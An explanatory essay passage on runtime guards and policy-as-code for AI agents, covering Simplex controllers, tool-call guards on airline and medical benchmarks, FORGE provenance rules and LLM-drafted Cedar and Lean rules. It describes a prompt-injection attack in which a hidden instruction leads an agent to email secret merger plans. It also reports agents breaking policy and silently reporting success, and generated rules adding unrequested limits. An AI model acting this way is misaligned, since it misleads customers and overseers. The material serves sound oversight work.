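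US mortgage lending had a prominent guard until recently. Fannie Mae, which buys home loans from lenders, assesses the risk of each loan with a program called Desktop Underwriter. The program also used to require a single borrower to have a credit score of at least 620, however good the rest of the application was. Fannie Mae (2025) removed this cut-off for new applications from 16 November 2025. According to Orrick's *Fannie Mae updates Selling Guide, removes minimum credit score* (2025), a law firm's summary, the program now relies on its own "comprehensive analysis of risk factors". Some people with lower scores can presumably now get a loan. But under the old rule, a borrower with a score of 610 knew exactly what the obstacle was, and an overseer knew that the program would accept no single borrower below 620. They can't learn either of these things from the risk assessment alone.

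A hospital could put a similar limit on a model that suggests doses. Suppose the model proposes 250 milligrams of a drug, and the pharmacy's maximum for a patient of that weight is 200. The guard can block the order or reduce it to 200. A pharmacist can check the maximum without knowing how the model arrived at 250.

Engineers developed the most thorough version of this idea for machines. The Simplex architecture dates from the 1990s, according to *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017). It pairs an advanced controller, which may be a learned model that nobody has verified, with a simple backup controller that engineers have certified in advance. A decision module, also certified, switches between them. In *A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022), the switching rule is essentially

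$$u_{\text{act}} = \begin{cases} u_{\text{des}} & \text{if the next state under } u_{\text{des}} \text{ is in } C_S,\\ u_{\text{b}} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Here *u*_des is the command that the advanced controller wants, *u*_b is the backup's command, and *C*_S is the set of safe states.

Suppose a driverless vehicle is heading for a wall at 10 metres a second, and its backup controller can brake at 2.5 metres per second squared. It needs 10²/(2 × 2.5) = 20 metres to stop, so a state is safe if the wall is at least 20 metres away. At 32 metres, the learned controller proposes keeping the same speed for another second. That would leave 22 metres, so the command passes. A second later, the same proposal would leave only 12 metres, so the backup brakes and the vehicle stops two metres short of the wall.

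Engineers need to verify only the backup and the switch that activates it, which is far easier than proving something about a neural network. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes such a system, which keeps fighter aircraft from hitting the ground. Its backup is a fixed manoeuvre, a roll followed by a pull-up. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021), Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues used checks during operation instead of proving the backup safe in advance. In one of their case studies, neural networks controlled groups of F-16 aircraft and occasionally gave unsafe commands, but the checks provably prevented collisions. Researchers use the related term "shielding" for a monitor that blocks or corrects any action that would violate a formal safety specification.

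Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues point out in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) that the guard can allow only what has been proved safe. If engineers could certify braking of only 2 metres per second squared, the vehicle would need 25 metres to stop, and the guard would intervene a second earlier.

### Cancelling a flight that has already left

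Guards for language models mostly control tool calls, which are commands that a model sends to other software. *τ²-Bench* (2025) is a benchmark in which language models with such tools, known as agents, deal with simulated customers. Its airline policy forbids an agent to cancel a trip if the customer has already flown any part of it. The version in *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy* (2025) also warns the agent that the booking software does not check the rules. With a guard, a forbidden request would go like this:

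1. A customer asks to cancel a return trip and get a refund. The outbound flight left an hour ago.
2. The model looks up the reservation and proposes a tool call to cancel it. The call has a fixed format, so another program can read it reliably.
3. The guard intercepts the call before it reaches the booking system and looks up each flight in the airline's database. The outbound flight has the status "flying", which in *τ-bench* (2024), the benchmark's first version, means that it has taken off but not landed.
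4. The guard blocks the call and tells the model why.
5. The model transfers the customer to a person, as the policy requires. If it keeps trying to cancel instead, a guard of the type in *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) eventually blocks the call for good and alerts a person, who receives the full history.

Without the guard, the booking system would cancel the trip, and the model would probably report success to the customer. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) found that 78% of one inexpensive model's failures on the airline tasks were silent, meaning that the database ended up wrong but no tool had reported an error.

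A guard also protects against persuasive customers. In one task, the customer gives false information to get a forbidden cancellation. The guarded agents handled this correctly in all 16 runs, and the unguarded ones in at most one of 16. The guard used information from the database, so the customer's false claims didn't affect its result.

### The Carnegie Mellon study

In *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, a study from Carnegie Mellon University, Hong, She and colleagues (2026) tried to find out in three steps how much of a real policy guards like this can enforce.

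They first reviewed 80 benchmarks that test whether agents are secure and safe. Of these, 49 gave the agent no safety requirements, and 19 gave only broad goals, such as refusing anything "unsafe" without defining the word. So 85% stated no verifiable requirement. Seven stated verifiable requirements, and the other five were unclear. One benchmark required agents to decline questions about private information but didn't explain what counts as private. It treated answering a question about a sales lead as a privacy violation in one task but expected an answer to a nearly identical question in another, so no guard could satisfy both. Much of the research on agent safety therefore measures behaviour against an unwritten standard, though the 85% doesn't show how many companies have vague policies, because these are researchers' tests.

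In the second step, the researchers went through the requirements of three benchmarks one by one: τ²-Bench's airline policy, CAR-bench (a voice assistant in a car) and MedAgentBench (an assistant for medical records). Excluding sentences that were not requirements on the agent, rules could enforce 42 of 51 requirements for the airline, 17 of 18 for the car and 34 of 57 for the medical assistant, or 93 of 126 (74%) overall. MedAgentBench had no safety policy, so the researchers generated one with language models and an automated hazard analysis, without medical experts. For the two policies that people wrote, rules could enforce 59 of 69 requirements (86%).

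Simple checks were enough for 88 of the 93 requirements. Most of these checks compare a tool call with the database, like the one for the flown flight. Others reject a call in the wrong format, make the customer confirm an action through a fixed procedure, or show a standard message instead of one the model wrote. The other five requirements, all medical, needed rules about the order of actions or the flow of information.

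Finally, the researchers ran the agents with and without guards. All of the agents had the full policy in their instructions.

| Benchmark | Model | Runs that broke an enforceable requirement, without guards | Tasks completed without guards | Tasks completed with guards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench, airline (50 tasks) | GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% |
| τ²-Bench, airline | GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
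| CAR-bench (100 tasks) | GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
| MedAgentBench (300 tasks), general-purpose tools | GPT-5 | 39% | 64% | 67% |
| MedAgentBench, eight specific tools | GPT-5 | 23% | 59% | 67% |
| MedAgentBench, hostile users (50 tasks), general-purpose tools | GPT-5 | 78% | not measured | not measured |
| MedAgentBench, hostile users, eight specific tools | GPT-5 | 62% | not measured | not measured |

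No run with guards broke an enforceable requirement. The experiment's design guaranteed this result, because the same code blocked violations and detected them. Even a badly written guard would have shown no violations. The rates without guards are more informative, though they include some runs in which the agent could not supply the information needed for a check.

Task completion rose in every comparison, although the increase was statistically significant only on CAR-bench and against the eight-tool version of MedAgentBench. This is the more surprising result, because people often assume that guards make an agent less useful. Hong and colleagues suggest that a block stops the agent from finishing with the wrong result, and that the message explaining the block helps it find a permitted alternative.

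Violations on the airline tasks fell from 52% with GPT-4o to 20% with GPT-5. Both models are well behind current ones, which probably violate fewer requirements. But an airline that only needs to stop agents from cancelling trips already flown can do so today with a database lookup, whichever model it uses.

### Rules about order and origin

Whether an action is safe can depend on what happened before it. An agent might email a supplier a summary of a public document as part of its job. If the agent has also read a secret file and a document from a stranger, the same email might be a leak, and a guard that examines only the email command can't distinguish the two cases.

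Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, built a program called FORGE to handle such cases. It records every message, tool call and result as an event, and links each event to the earlier ones that may have influenced it. The policy is in Datalog, a language for if-then rules that derive new facts from known ones. In plain English, the rules for the email are:

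- An event is tainted if it comes from an untrusted source or depends on a tainted event.
- An event carries secrets if it comes from a sensitive file or depends on an event that carries secrets.
- Block an email to an outsider if it is tainted and carries secrets.

The first two rules refer to themselves, so FORGE can follow a chain of any length. Suppose a supplier's document contains a hidden instruction to send out the company's merger plans. After reading the document, the agent reads the plans and tries to email them. FORGE traces the email back to both files and blocks it. The guard is therefore a small rules engine that uses forward chaining, as the bank's original engine did.

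In a test of this attack, a GPT-4.1-mini agent with written instructions not to leak data sent the secret plans to the attacker in all five trials. With FORGE, the agent never sent the plans to the attacker, and it still sent a legitimate internal email every time.

FORGE can also enforce the order of actions. In a system for researching drug side effects, agents were required to get a supervisor's approval before querying a US government database. They made 40 unapproved queries in 15 trials without FORGE and none with it. All 15 answers were correct in both cases. Another policy stops a programming agent from publishing code until a security scan has covered every recent edit, so if the agent edits the code after a scan, it must scan again.

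A bank's language model may read a letter in which a loan applicant has hidden an instruction to approve the loan. A rule about the origin of data could require the income figure behind any approval to come from payroll records, not the letter. The bank could also use a rule about the order of steps to prevent the model from refusing anyone before it has retrieved their credit file.

Palumbo and colleagues also tested Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which are newer than the models the Carnegie Mellon team tested. FORGE still had to block at least one action in 68 of 600 airline trials (11%). With FORGE, average task success rose from 74.7% to 81.5% on the airline tasks and from 86.3% to 87.4% on similar tasks for a shop, although Gemini's fell slightly on the airline tasks.

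Defending against hidden instructions interfered more with ordinary tasks. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of such attacks, FORGE cut the attackers' success rate from 14.1% to 0.9%, but the agent's completion rate on ordinary tasks fell from 83.7% to 62.5%. Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, found a larger drop in task completion when their guards allowed agents to read data but not change it. The success rate of direct attacks fell from 57.9% to 5.9%, and completion of ordinary tasks fell from 53.1% to 12.5%. Guards seem to interfere little when they block actions that are never acceptable, like cancelling a trip that has already been flown, and much more when they block actions that are usually fine, such as sending an email after reading a stranger's document.

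### Guards can be wrong too

Reddy and colleagues checked their airline guards one at a time. They counted a block as correct if the benchmark's reference solution also avoided the blocked action.

| Guard | Blocks | Correct blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Cancellation must be allowed | 161 | 161 |
| Agent must read a record before changing it | 90 | 70 |
| Baggage changes must follow the allowance | 42 | 2 |
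| Limits on changing the cheapest tickets | 18 | 15 |
| Number of passengers can't change | 9 | 9 |

The baggage guard was wrong 40 times out of 42. Its developers wrote it as a short, readable program with the policy in front of them, but they needed the reference solutions to discover how badly it worked. The overall results hid the problem because a set of four guards that included this one still raised the inexpensive model's success rate from 29.6% to 42.0%. Auditors should therefore ask for each guard's record separately.

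Designers also have to choose what happens when a guard breaks. Reddy and colleagues let the action proceed if a guard crashes, so a programming error can't stop ordinary business. LeanGuard, the system that Sankar and colleagues built, blocks the action if any information it needs is missing or malformed. Letting actions proceed risks repeating the amiodarone failure, in which a change to the hospital's data quietly disabled an alert for years. If a broken guard blocked actions instead, customers would start complaining within hours. A bank would probably want to block large payments when a guard fails, but it could let minor account changes proceed as long as it logs every crash and someone reads the log.

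### What guards cannot cover

A guard can enforce a requirement reliably only if a program can decide whether an action meets it. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) proves that, for models that can produce any text, a guard can block every forbidden output and pass every permitted one only if an algorithm can decide whether an output violates the policy. If no algorithm can, a guard that blocks every forbidden output must also block infinitely many permitted ones. The proof doesn't show how often a guard would go wrong in practice.

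The Carnegie Mellon team found 33 requirements that its rules could not enforce. Some concerned tone, such as staying neutral with a patient. Others told the agent not to invent information, to follow a set procedure in a conversation, or to use common sense. For example, the airline's agents must not offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it. Hong and colleagues note that a stricter rule would be enforceable, such as one that blocks compensation until the customer's reply is exactly the word "compensation". But that rule would give nothing to a customer who writes "I think you owe me something for this", which defeats part of the policy's purpose.

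Guards on tool calls also miss harm caused by what the agent says. LeanGuard reports that attacks of this kind still succeeded in 30.2% of guarded customer-service and travel conversations, compared with 41.0% without guards. Hong and colleagues cite Air Canada, which had to pay a customer its chatbot had misled. A guard on bookings and refunds would not have stopped the chatbot from giving the wrong advice.

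Even an enforceable rule depends on what the guard can observe. FORGE's guarantee holds only if every relevant action passes through the guard and the facts the guard receives are accurate. The first condition fails if an agent reaches the network by a route the designers forgot, and the second fails if the airline's database lists a departed flight as still on the ground.

Sometimes a guard relies on another model for the facts its rules check. A FORGE policy for a personal assistant lets a manager's assistant learn when an employee is free, but not why. To enforce it, FORGE has a language model check whether each reply mentions something like a medical appointment. If the language model misses one, the guard lets the reply through. LeanGuard requires the customer's consent for many changes, and in tests a separate model decided whether the customer had given it. An audit found cases where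 that model was wrong. *NOMOS* (2026) notes that VeriGuard verifies its policy code in advance but uses a language model during operation to fill in the values that the code checks. In each case the rule is exact, but proving or reading it does not show whether the other model judged the facts correctly.

The guards also need maintenance. FORGE's airline and shop policies have several dozen rules each, and LeanGuard needed 45 rules for 43 tools. A company with hundreds of tools could end up with the same problem as XCON, where many rules changed every year and people lost track of how they interacted. Changing the model can also create work, because guards that suit one model may block too much with another. With GPT-5.2, Reddy and colleagues' guards did more good than harm overall, but three tasks went worse. Having a language model draft the rules saves some writing, but someone still has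 to check them.

Guards have an advantage over a full rules engine here because they only need to cover what is forbidden, while a rules engine must also produce an answer for every permitted case. The bank can start with the five or six actions it most wants to prevent and leave the rest to the model.

### A permitted action can be a wrong decision

Suppose the bank's guards stop its language model from lending more than $20,000 or approving anyone under 18. The model then refuses a 40-year-old who wants $5,000, because the application is full of spelling mistakes. The guards don't block this refusal, because refusing a small loan is always permitted. The bank can prove that its model never makes a forbidden loan, but that proof doesn't protect applicants from refusals like this one.

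The test results show the same gap. With guards, GPT-5 broke none of the enforceable requirements but failed to complete about three in ten tasks. In one of Reddy and colleagues' airline tasks, the agent kept running into the same rejection from the guard and failed all five trials. Driverless cars can have this problem too. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that their guards mostly focus on immediate dangers such as collisions. A car could satisfy all of these guards and still take a route from which it can no longer reach its destination.

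*ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026), a framework for testing the advice that language models give to industrial plants, scores the diagnosis and the proposed action separately. A model may correctly identify a cooling failure in a reactor and then recommend a step it has no authority to take. Or it may misread the fault but sensibly recommend that the operators wait and check. A guard would stop the forbidden step and rightly let the cautious advice through, but it would not reveal that the diagnosis behind that advice was wrong.

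A forbidden action can also lead to the right result. Palumbo and colleagues examined the shop tasks that agents did without FORGE. In 17 trials, the agent looked up product information before verifying the customer's identity, which the policy prohibits, and 13 of those trials still got full marks. An auditor who only compares outcomes would miss these violations, and one who only reads the guards' logs would miss the refused applicant.

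A bank can also guard refusals. The software could send every proposed refusal of an applicant with no missed payments to a loan officer, much as row B of the bank's old decision table referred people with many inquiries. The officer could then overturn wrong refusals, though the model itself would be no more accurate. If the model proposed 10,000 such refusals a year and each took ten minutes to review, the bank would need about 1,700 hours of an officer's time, or roughly one full-time job.

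## Rules written by language models

A full rules engine takes far more writing than a guard. A language model can draft the rules, and an ordinary engine can then apply them. The bank would use the model only when it created or revised its lending policy. Each application would go through fixed rules, so the same facts would always get the same answer, and the bank could log which rule produced it. Engineers call this policy-as-code, meaning a policy written in a formal language that a program can enforce.

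The arrangement matters because the cost of writing and updating rules, which Digital knew well from XCON, was a main reason for giving them up. That cost is still high. Han and colleagues report that Direct File, the US government's online tax filing system, cost at least $16 million and took more than two years to build.

Using rules does not necessarily improve accuracy. *ToolGuardian* (Ravindran and Deochake, 2026) compared three ways of deciding whether an AI agent may use a tool: logical rules, a conventional scoring program and a language model. Given the same facts, all three got all 20 test scenarios right. The advantage of the rules was that an auditor could reproduce and trace each decision.

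### From policy text to enforced rules

Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, describe a complete pipeline. They tested it on the policy for a medical records assistant from the Carnegie Mellon study of guards. It has six steps:

1. **Source.** The pipeline takes in the agent's instructions, the descriptions of its tools and the written policy.
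2. **Vocabulary.** A program turns the tool descriptions into a schema, which lists the actions and fields that a rule may mention.
3. **Draft.** A language model writes rules in Cedar, a policy language from Amazon Web Services.
4. **Formal checks.** Cedar's own tools look for syntax errors, fields that are not in the schema, rules that have no effect, and contradictions. The model sees the errors and can try again up to three times.
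5. **Critic.** Another language model compares the draft with the original text and sends back objections.
6. **Enforcement.** The Cedar engine, which runs outside the agent, checks every tool call against the finished rules. If the engine fails, it blocks the call.

Only step 4 gives definite answers, and it does not use the policy. The critic in step 5 reads the policy, but it may misread a sentence in the same way as the model that drafted the rule.

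### One sentence of policy

The hospital policy tells the agent to mark an order as urgent only if the user has asked for that. Hospitals call the highest priority "stat". In simplified Cedar, the rule is:

```
forbid (principal, action, resource)
when { context.tool == "order_test" &&
       context.priority == "stat" &&
       context.userAskedForUrgency == false };
```

Without the last condition, the rule would still pass the syntax check and mention only known fields, but it would block every urgent order, including one that a physician had explicitly requested. According to a comment in the published rules, an earlier version made this mistake and blocked urgent orders that users had authorised.

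The corrected rule depends on choices that the policy doesn't mention. Separate software searches the messages for words like "rush" and "urgent" to decide whether the user asked for urgency, so "this is not urgent" might count as a request. If the result of that search is missing, the published rule doesn't apply and the urgent order goes through. Another rule in the set, which requires the user's confirmation before any change to a record, instead blocks the change when the information it needs is missing.

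When a language model translates a policy into rules, it sometimes adds limits that the policy doesn't contain. Under the hospital's policy, the agent should retrieve only what it needs. The corresponding rule blocks requests for more than 50 records, a figure described in a comment as a heuristic. Fifty may be sensible, but someone at the hospital should choose the limit, and the formal checks would also have accepted 5 or 5,000.

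### How much of the policy the rules cover

Mondl and colleagues count 88 rules in the policy, of which the Carnegie Mellon team had coded 23 by hand. They report that their pipeline covers substantially more but don't give a number. Their appendix prints 39 rules that block something. Of these, 19 cite the policy as their source, and 20 cite the Carnegie Mellon team's tool code, which a language model transcribed separately to make the comparison fair. One generated rule may cover several policy rules or only part of one, so 19 and 23 are not directly comparable. Still, the claim of wider coverage is hard to check. Four of the policy's eight sections have no generated rules because they concern matters like tone and clinical reasoning.

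The main evidence comes from Mondl and colleagues, who replayed recordings of agents that had already worked under the hand-written guards. The generated rules blocked something in 167 of 300 ordinary tasks, so they enforce requirements that the hand-written ones did not. But agents tried to change a record in 86 of those tasks, and the rules blocked 85 of them, which would make the assistant unusable in a hospital. The agents may have kept breaking the policy, for instance by not getting confirmation, or the rules may be too strict. The replay can't determine which, because a recorded agent can't correct its behavior after a block.

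One pair of rules is certainly too strict. A rule copied from the tool code blocks any order whose stated priority is not "stat". This suits the benchmark's tasks but makes no sense in a hospital. Together with the rule about urgency, it prevents the agent from ever marking an order as routine and lets it mark one as "stat" only if the user asked for urgency. A check for rules with opposite decisions would miss this problem because both rules are prohibitions.

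The source tags are an improvement on older rule sets such as MYCIN's, where the reasons for rules were often missing. A reviewer can use the tags to trace a rule to the paragraph or line of code behind it, and would quickly find the source of the "stat" requirement.

### Rule sets that keep growing

A rule set needs new rules as new cases come up, and each addition can upset the old ones. Nguyen, Miculicich and colleagues (2026), in *VEPA*, built a system in which a language model revises an agent's guards after feedback on their decisions. Every rule *r* has a condition and a decision *d*, which is to allow or refuse. Its scope is the set of all events that meet the condition. Two rules conflict if

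$$d_r \neq d_{r'} \quad\text{and}\quad \text{Scope}(r) \cap \text{Scope}(r') \neq \varnothing.$$

An update causes a regression on an event *e*, whose correct decision is *y*, if

$$G_{\text{old}}(e) = y \quad\text{but}\quad G_{\text{new}}(e) \neq y,$$

where *G* is the decision of the whole rule set.

Suppose an existing rule forbids sending confidential data outside the company. After a complaint, the model proposes a rule that allows any email to an auditor. The verifier looks for an event that matches both rules, finds a confidential file addressed to an outside auditor, and rejects the update. It returns this example to the model, which can then narrow one of the rules. The model can also add, delete, split or merge rules. Every field takes its values from a fixed list, so the verifier can rule out conflicts for all possible events, but it has to replay past cases to check for regressions.

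VEPA never accepts a conflict but accepts some regressions. It scores each candidate on how well it repairs recent failures and preserves earlier correct decisions, then picks the candidate with the highest value for the lower of its two scores. An overseer should therefore ask for the list of cases that an update is known to break.

A rule that passes these checks still has no effect until enough past cases support it. The system starts by treating every error rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. After *s* supporting cases and no contradictions, the probability that the rule's error rate is above 5% is

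$$0.95^{\,s+1}.$$

VEPA activates a rule once the estimated chance that it is wrong more than 5% of the time falls below one half. This takes 13 cases if none contradict the rule, about 32 if one does, and about 51 if two do. The standard is lenient, since a rule activated after 13 cases still has a 49% chance of being wrong more than 5% of the time. Getting that chance below 5% would take 58 cases with no contradictions. Nguyen and colleagues also acknowledge that the evidence can include the cases that prompted the rule, which makes the rule look better than it is.

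They tested VEPA on a mixed stream of cases from three benchmarks of agent safety and security:

| System | How it stores what it learns | F1 score | Earlier correct decisions that became wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| VEPA | formal rules from a language model | 0.86 | 3.8% |
| LiSA | policy notes in ordinary language | 0.80 | 8.5% |
| RIPPER | rules fitted without a language model | 0.79 | 12.7% |
| AGrail | checklist in ordinary language | 0.78 | 7.5% |

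The F1 score runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both wrong approvals and wrong refusals. The comparison somewhat favours VEPA because the F1 scores were calculated only on events that its active rules covered. Those rules covered about 80% to 89% of events on the separate benchmarks. Removing the verifier lowered the F1 score by 0.13, more than removing any other part, so the formal check improved the decisions as well as making them easier to audit.

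VEPA's guarantees apply only after a language model has converted the raw event into fields, and that model can make mistakes. The list of fields is also fixed, so if a new danger depends on something that no field records, VEPA can't write a rule about it, however much feedback it gets.

### Tax and benefit law as code

Tax forms suit this approach because they already divide the law into small calculations. Han and colleagues had language models write one function for each box on a form, ran the program on completed returns, and had the model fix the functions that gave wrong values. The finished program has more than 10,000 lines of Lean, a language for writing both programs and proofs about them. These are the shares of test returns for the 2025 tax year that the programs got exactly right:

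| Model | First draft | After repairs to the whole program | After repairs box by box |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 52.5% | 95% | 85% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 55% | 92.5% | 72.5% |

GPT-6 had scored only 66% when it answered directly with web search. Repairs can also make a program less accurate. For the 2024 tax year, GPT-6's first draft got every return right, but repairing the whole program lowered the share of correct returns to 86.3%.

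The perfect score came from 51 test returns that exercised only about 73% of the program's branches, the alternative paths it can take depending on the taxpayer's circumstances. Mistakes in the other branches could not have affected the score, and those branches probably apply to unusual taxpayers.

Language models have been tested less on benefit rules. In early 2025, researchers at Georgetown University used them to try to turn eligibility rules for food assistance and Medicaid into code. According to Digital Government Hub's *AI-Powered Rules as Code*, the models did better with detailed prompts and simple policy logic, and people still had to review the output. Models have improved a lot since then, so the need for review is the finding most likely to still hold.

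Unlike tax forms, most laws don't come with worked answers, so someone has to read the law and write an answer key. A program can then score well by sharing that person's misreading. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (Bae, 2026) avoided this by using 10,901 annual records in which listed Korean companies disclosed whether they counted as small or medium-sized. Bae's coded version of the law agreed with 83–86% of the records. Adding one transitional provision, which let companies that qualified under the old rules keep their status until March 2018, raised agreement to 89–90%. The provision is in the notes to an amendment rather than the main text, so a rule drafted from the main text alone could pass every formal check and still misclassify these companies.

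Four language models also wrote versions of the rule. Giving them the right provisions appeared to help less when Bae graded their versions against the records than against Bae's own reading. Official records are not always a good standard either, because code that perfectly reproduced Robodebt's debts would have matched the government's records but broken the law.

Translating law into formal rules can expose faults in the law itself. *LLM-Assisted Formalization Enables Deterministic Detection of Statutory Inconsistency*, a 2025 paper on the US tax code, reports that GPT-4o struggled to find an inconsistency without expert guidance, but that formal rules written with its help made detection reliable.

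### What a proof leaves open

Language models can now write proofs in addition to rules. Han and colleagues randomly selected 50 boxes from a tax program written by Claude Opus 5.5 and used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to compare each with a human-written version. Claude Code proved that 43 were equivalent and found inputs on which the other seven gave different answers. Opus had made the error in six of these. In the seventh, the human programmer had used $400,000 for some widowed taxpayers where the instructions specify $200,000. The method did well here, but if both versions had contained the $400,000 error, it would have proved them equivalent.

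A proof that code meets its formal specification does not show that the specification matches the policy. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that must sort a list. If the specification requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list meets it. The paper's benchmark includes 182 programs that pass verification even though their specifications do not match the written requests.

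A specification can also be wrong by accident. *AuXSpec* (2026) reports that 14 of 300 formal specifications for programming problems contained an error. Human reviewers found nine of these errors after a proof of the wrong statement had succeeded. Proof attempts exposed two that the reviewers had missed, and both methods found the remaining three. Because each method caught errors that the other missed, an organisation that has the resources for both should use both.

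Amster and colleagues propose translating the formal rule back into English. One model describes the rule without seeing the original request, so it can't just repeat the request, and a second model compares the two descriptions. In one case the request was to remove the first item from a list, but the back-translation described removing the last. The researchers tested the method on programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier, and averaged how often it accepted good specifications and how often it flagged bad ones. Back-translation scored 93%, compared with 84% for asking one model whether the request and the specification matched. The benefit almost disappeared when the strongest model was the judge and the simpler method had the same list of harmless differences to ignore.

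### Can reviewers keep up?

Someone who knows the policy still has to decide whether the rules express it. Kaufman, Murali and colleagues tested a similar task in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026). They showed 86 Python programmers short functions with machine-written assertions, which are formal statements of conditions a function's result should satisfy. The programmers recognised 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and were about equally confident either way. More experienced programmers did no better.

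Plain-English explanations didn't help overall. Accuracy was 54% when the explanation left out part of what the assertion required and 63% with no explanation, though that difference could be due to chance. Confidence still rose. A bank that gives reviewers a model's summary next to each rule may therefore get faster approvals without better review.

At these rates, bulk review would be feasible but inaccurate. Suppose a model drafts 3,000 rules, about as many as Digital changed in a year, and 150 of them are wrong. Participants spent a little over two minutes on each assertion, so one person could review the whole set in about three weeks. But that person would reject about 740 good rules and 74 bad ones, and approve the other 76 bad ones.

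The calculation is rough because the assertions in the experiment came from old models, and half of them were wrong. Policy staff reading a decision table might do better than programmers reading Python, since ONCOCIN's specialists found tables much easier than lists of rules. But reviewers who expect nearly every rule to be right may look less carefully.

Reviewers could instead judge individual cases. Bae mentions earlier work in which a solver found inputs on which machine-written versions of the same EU provisions disagreed. The bank could have two models translate its policy separately, then ask a loan officer how the policy applies to each type of applicant the two versions treat differently. The officer would need to know the policy but not Cedar or Lean. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) proposes automating the comparison, accepting a specification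 only if a solver proves that two versions, written in different formal languages, are equivalent.

Two models can still misread a sentence in the same way, and the officer would then see no disagreement. Staff would also have to write some cases themselves, starting with the people the policy makes exceptions for. *Intent Formalization* (2026) points out that only the user can say whether a specification is right, and for the bank's rules the user is whoever is responsible for the lending policy.
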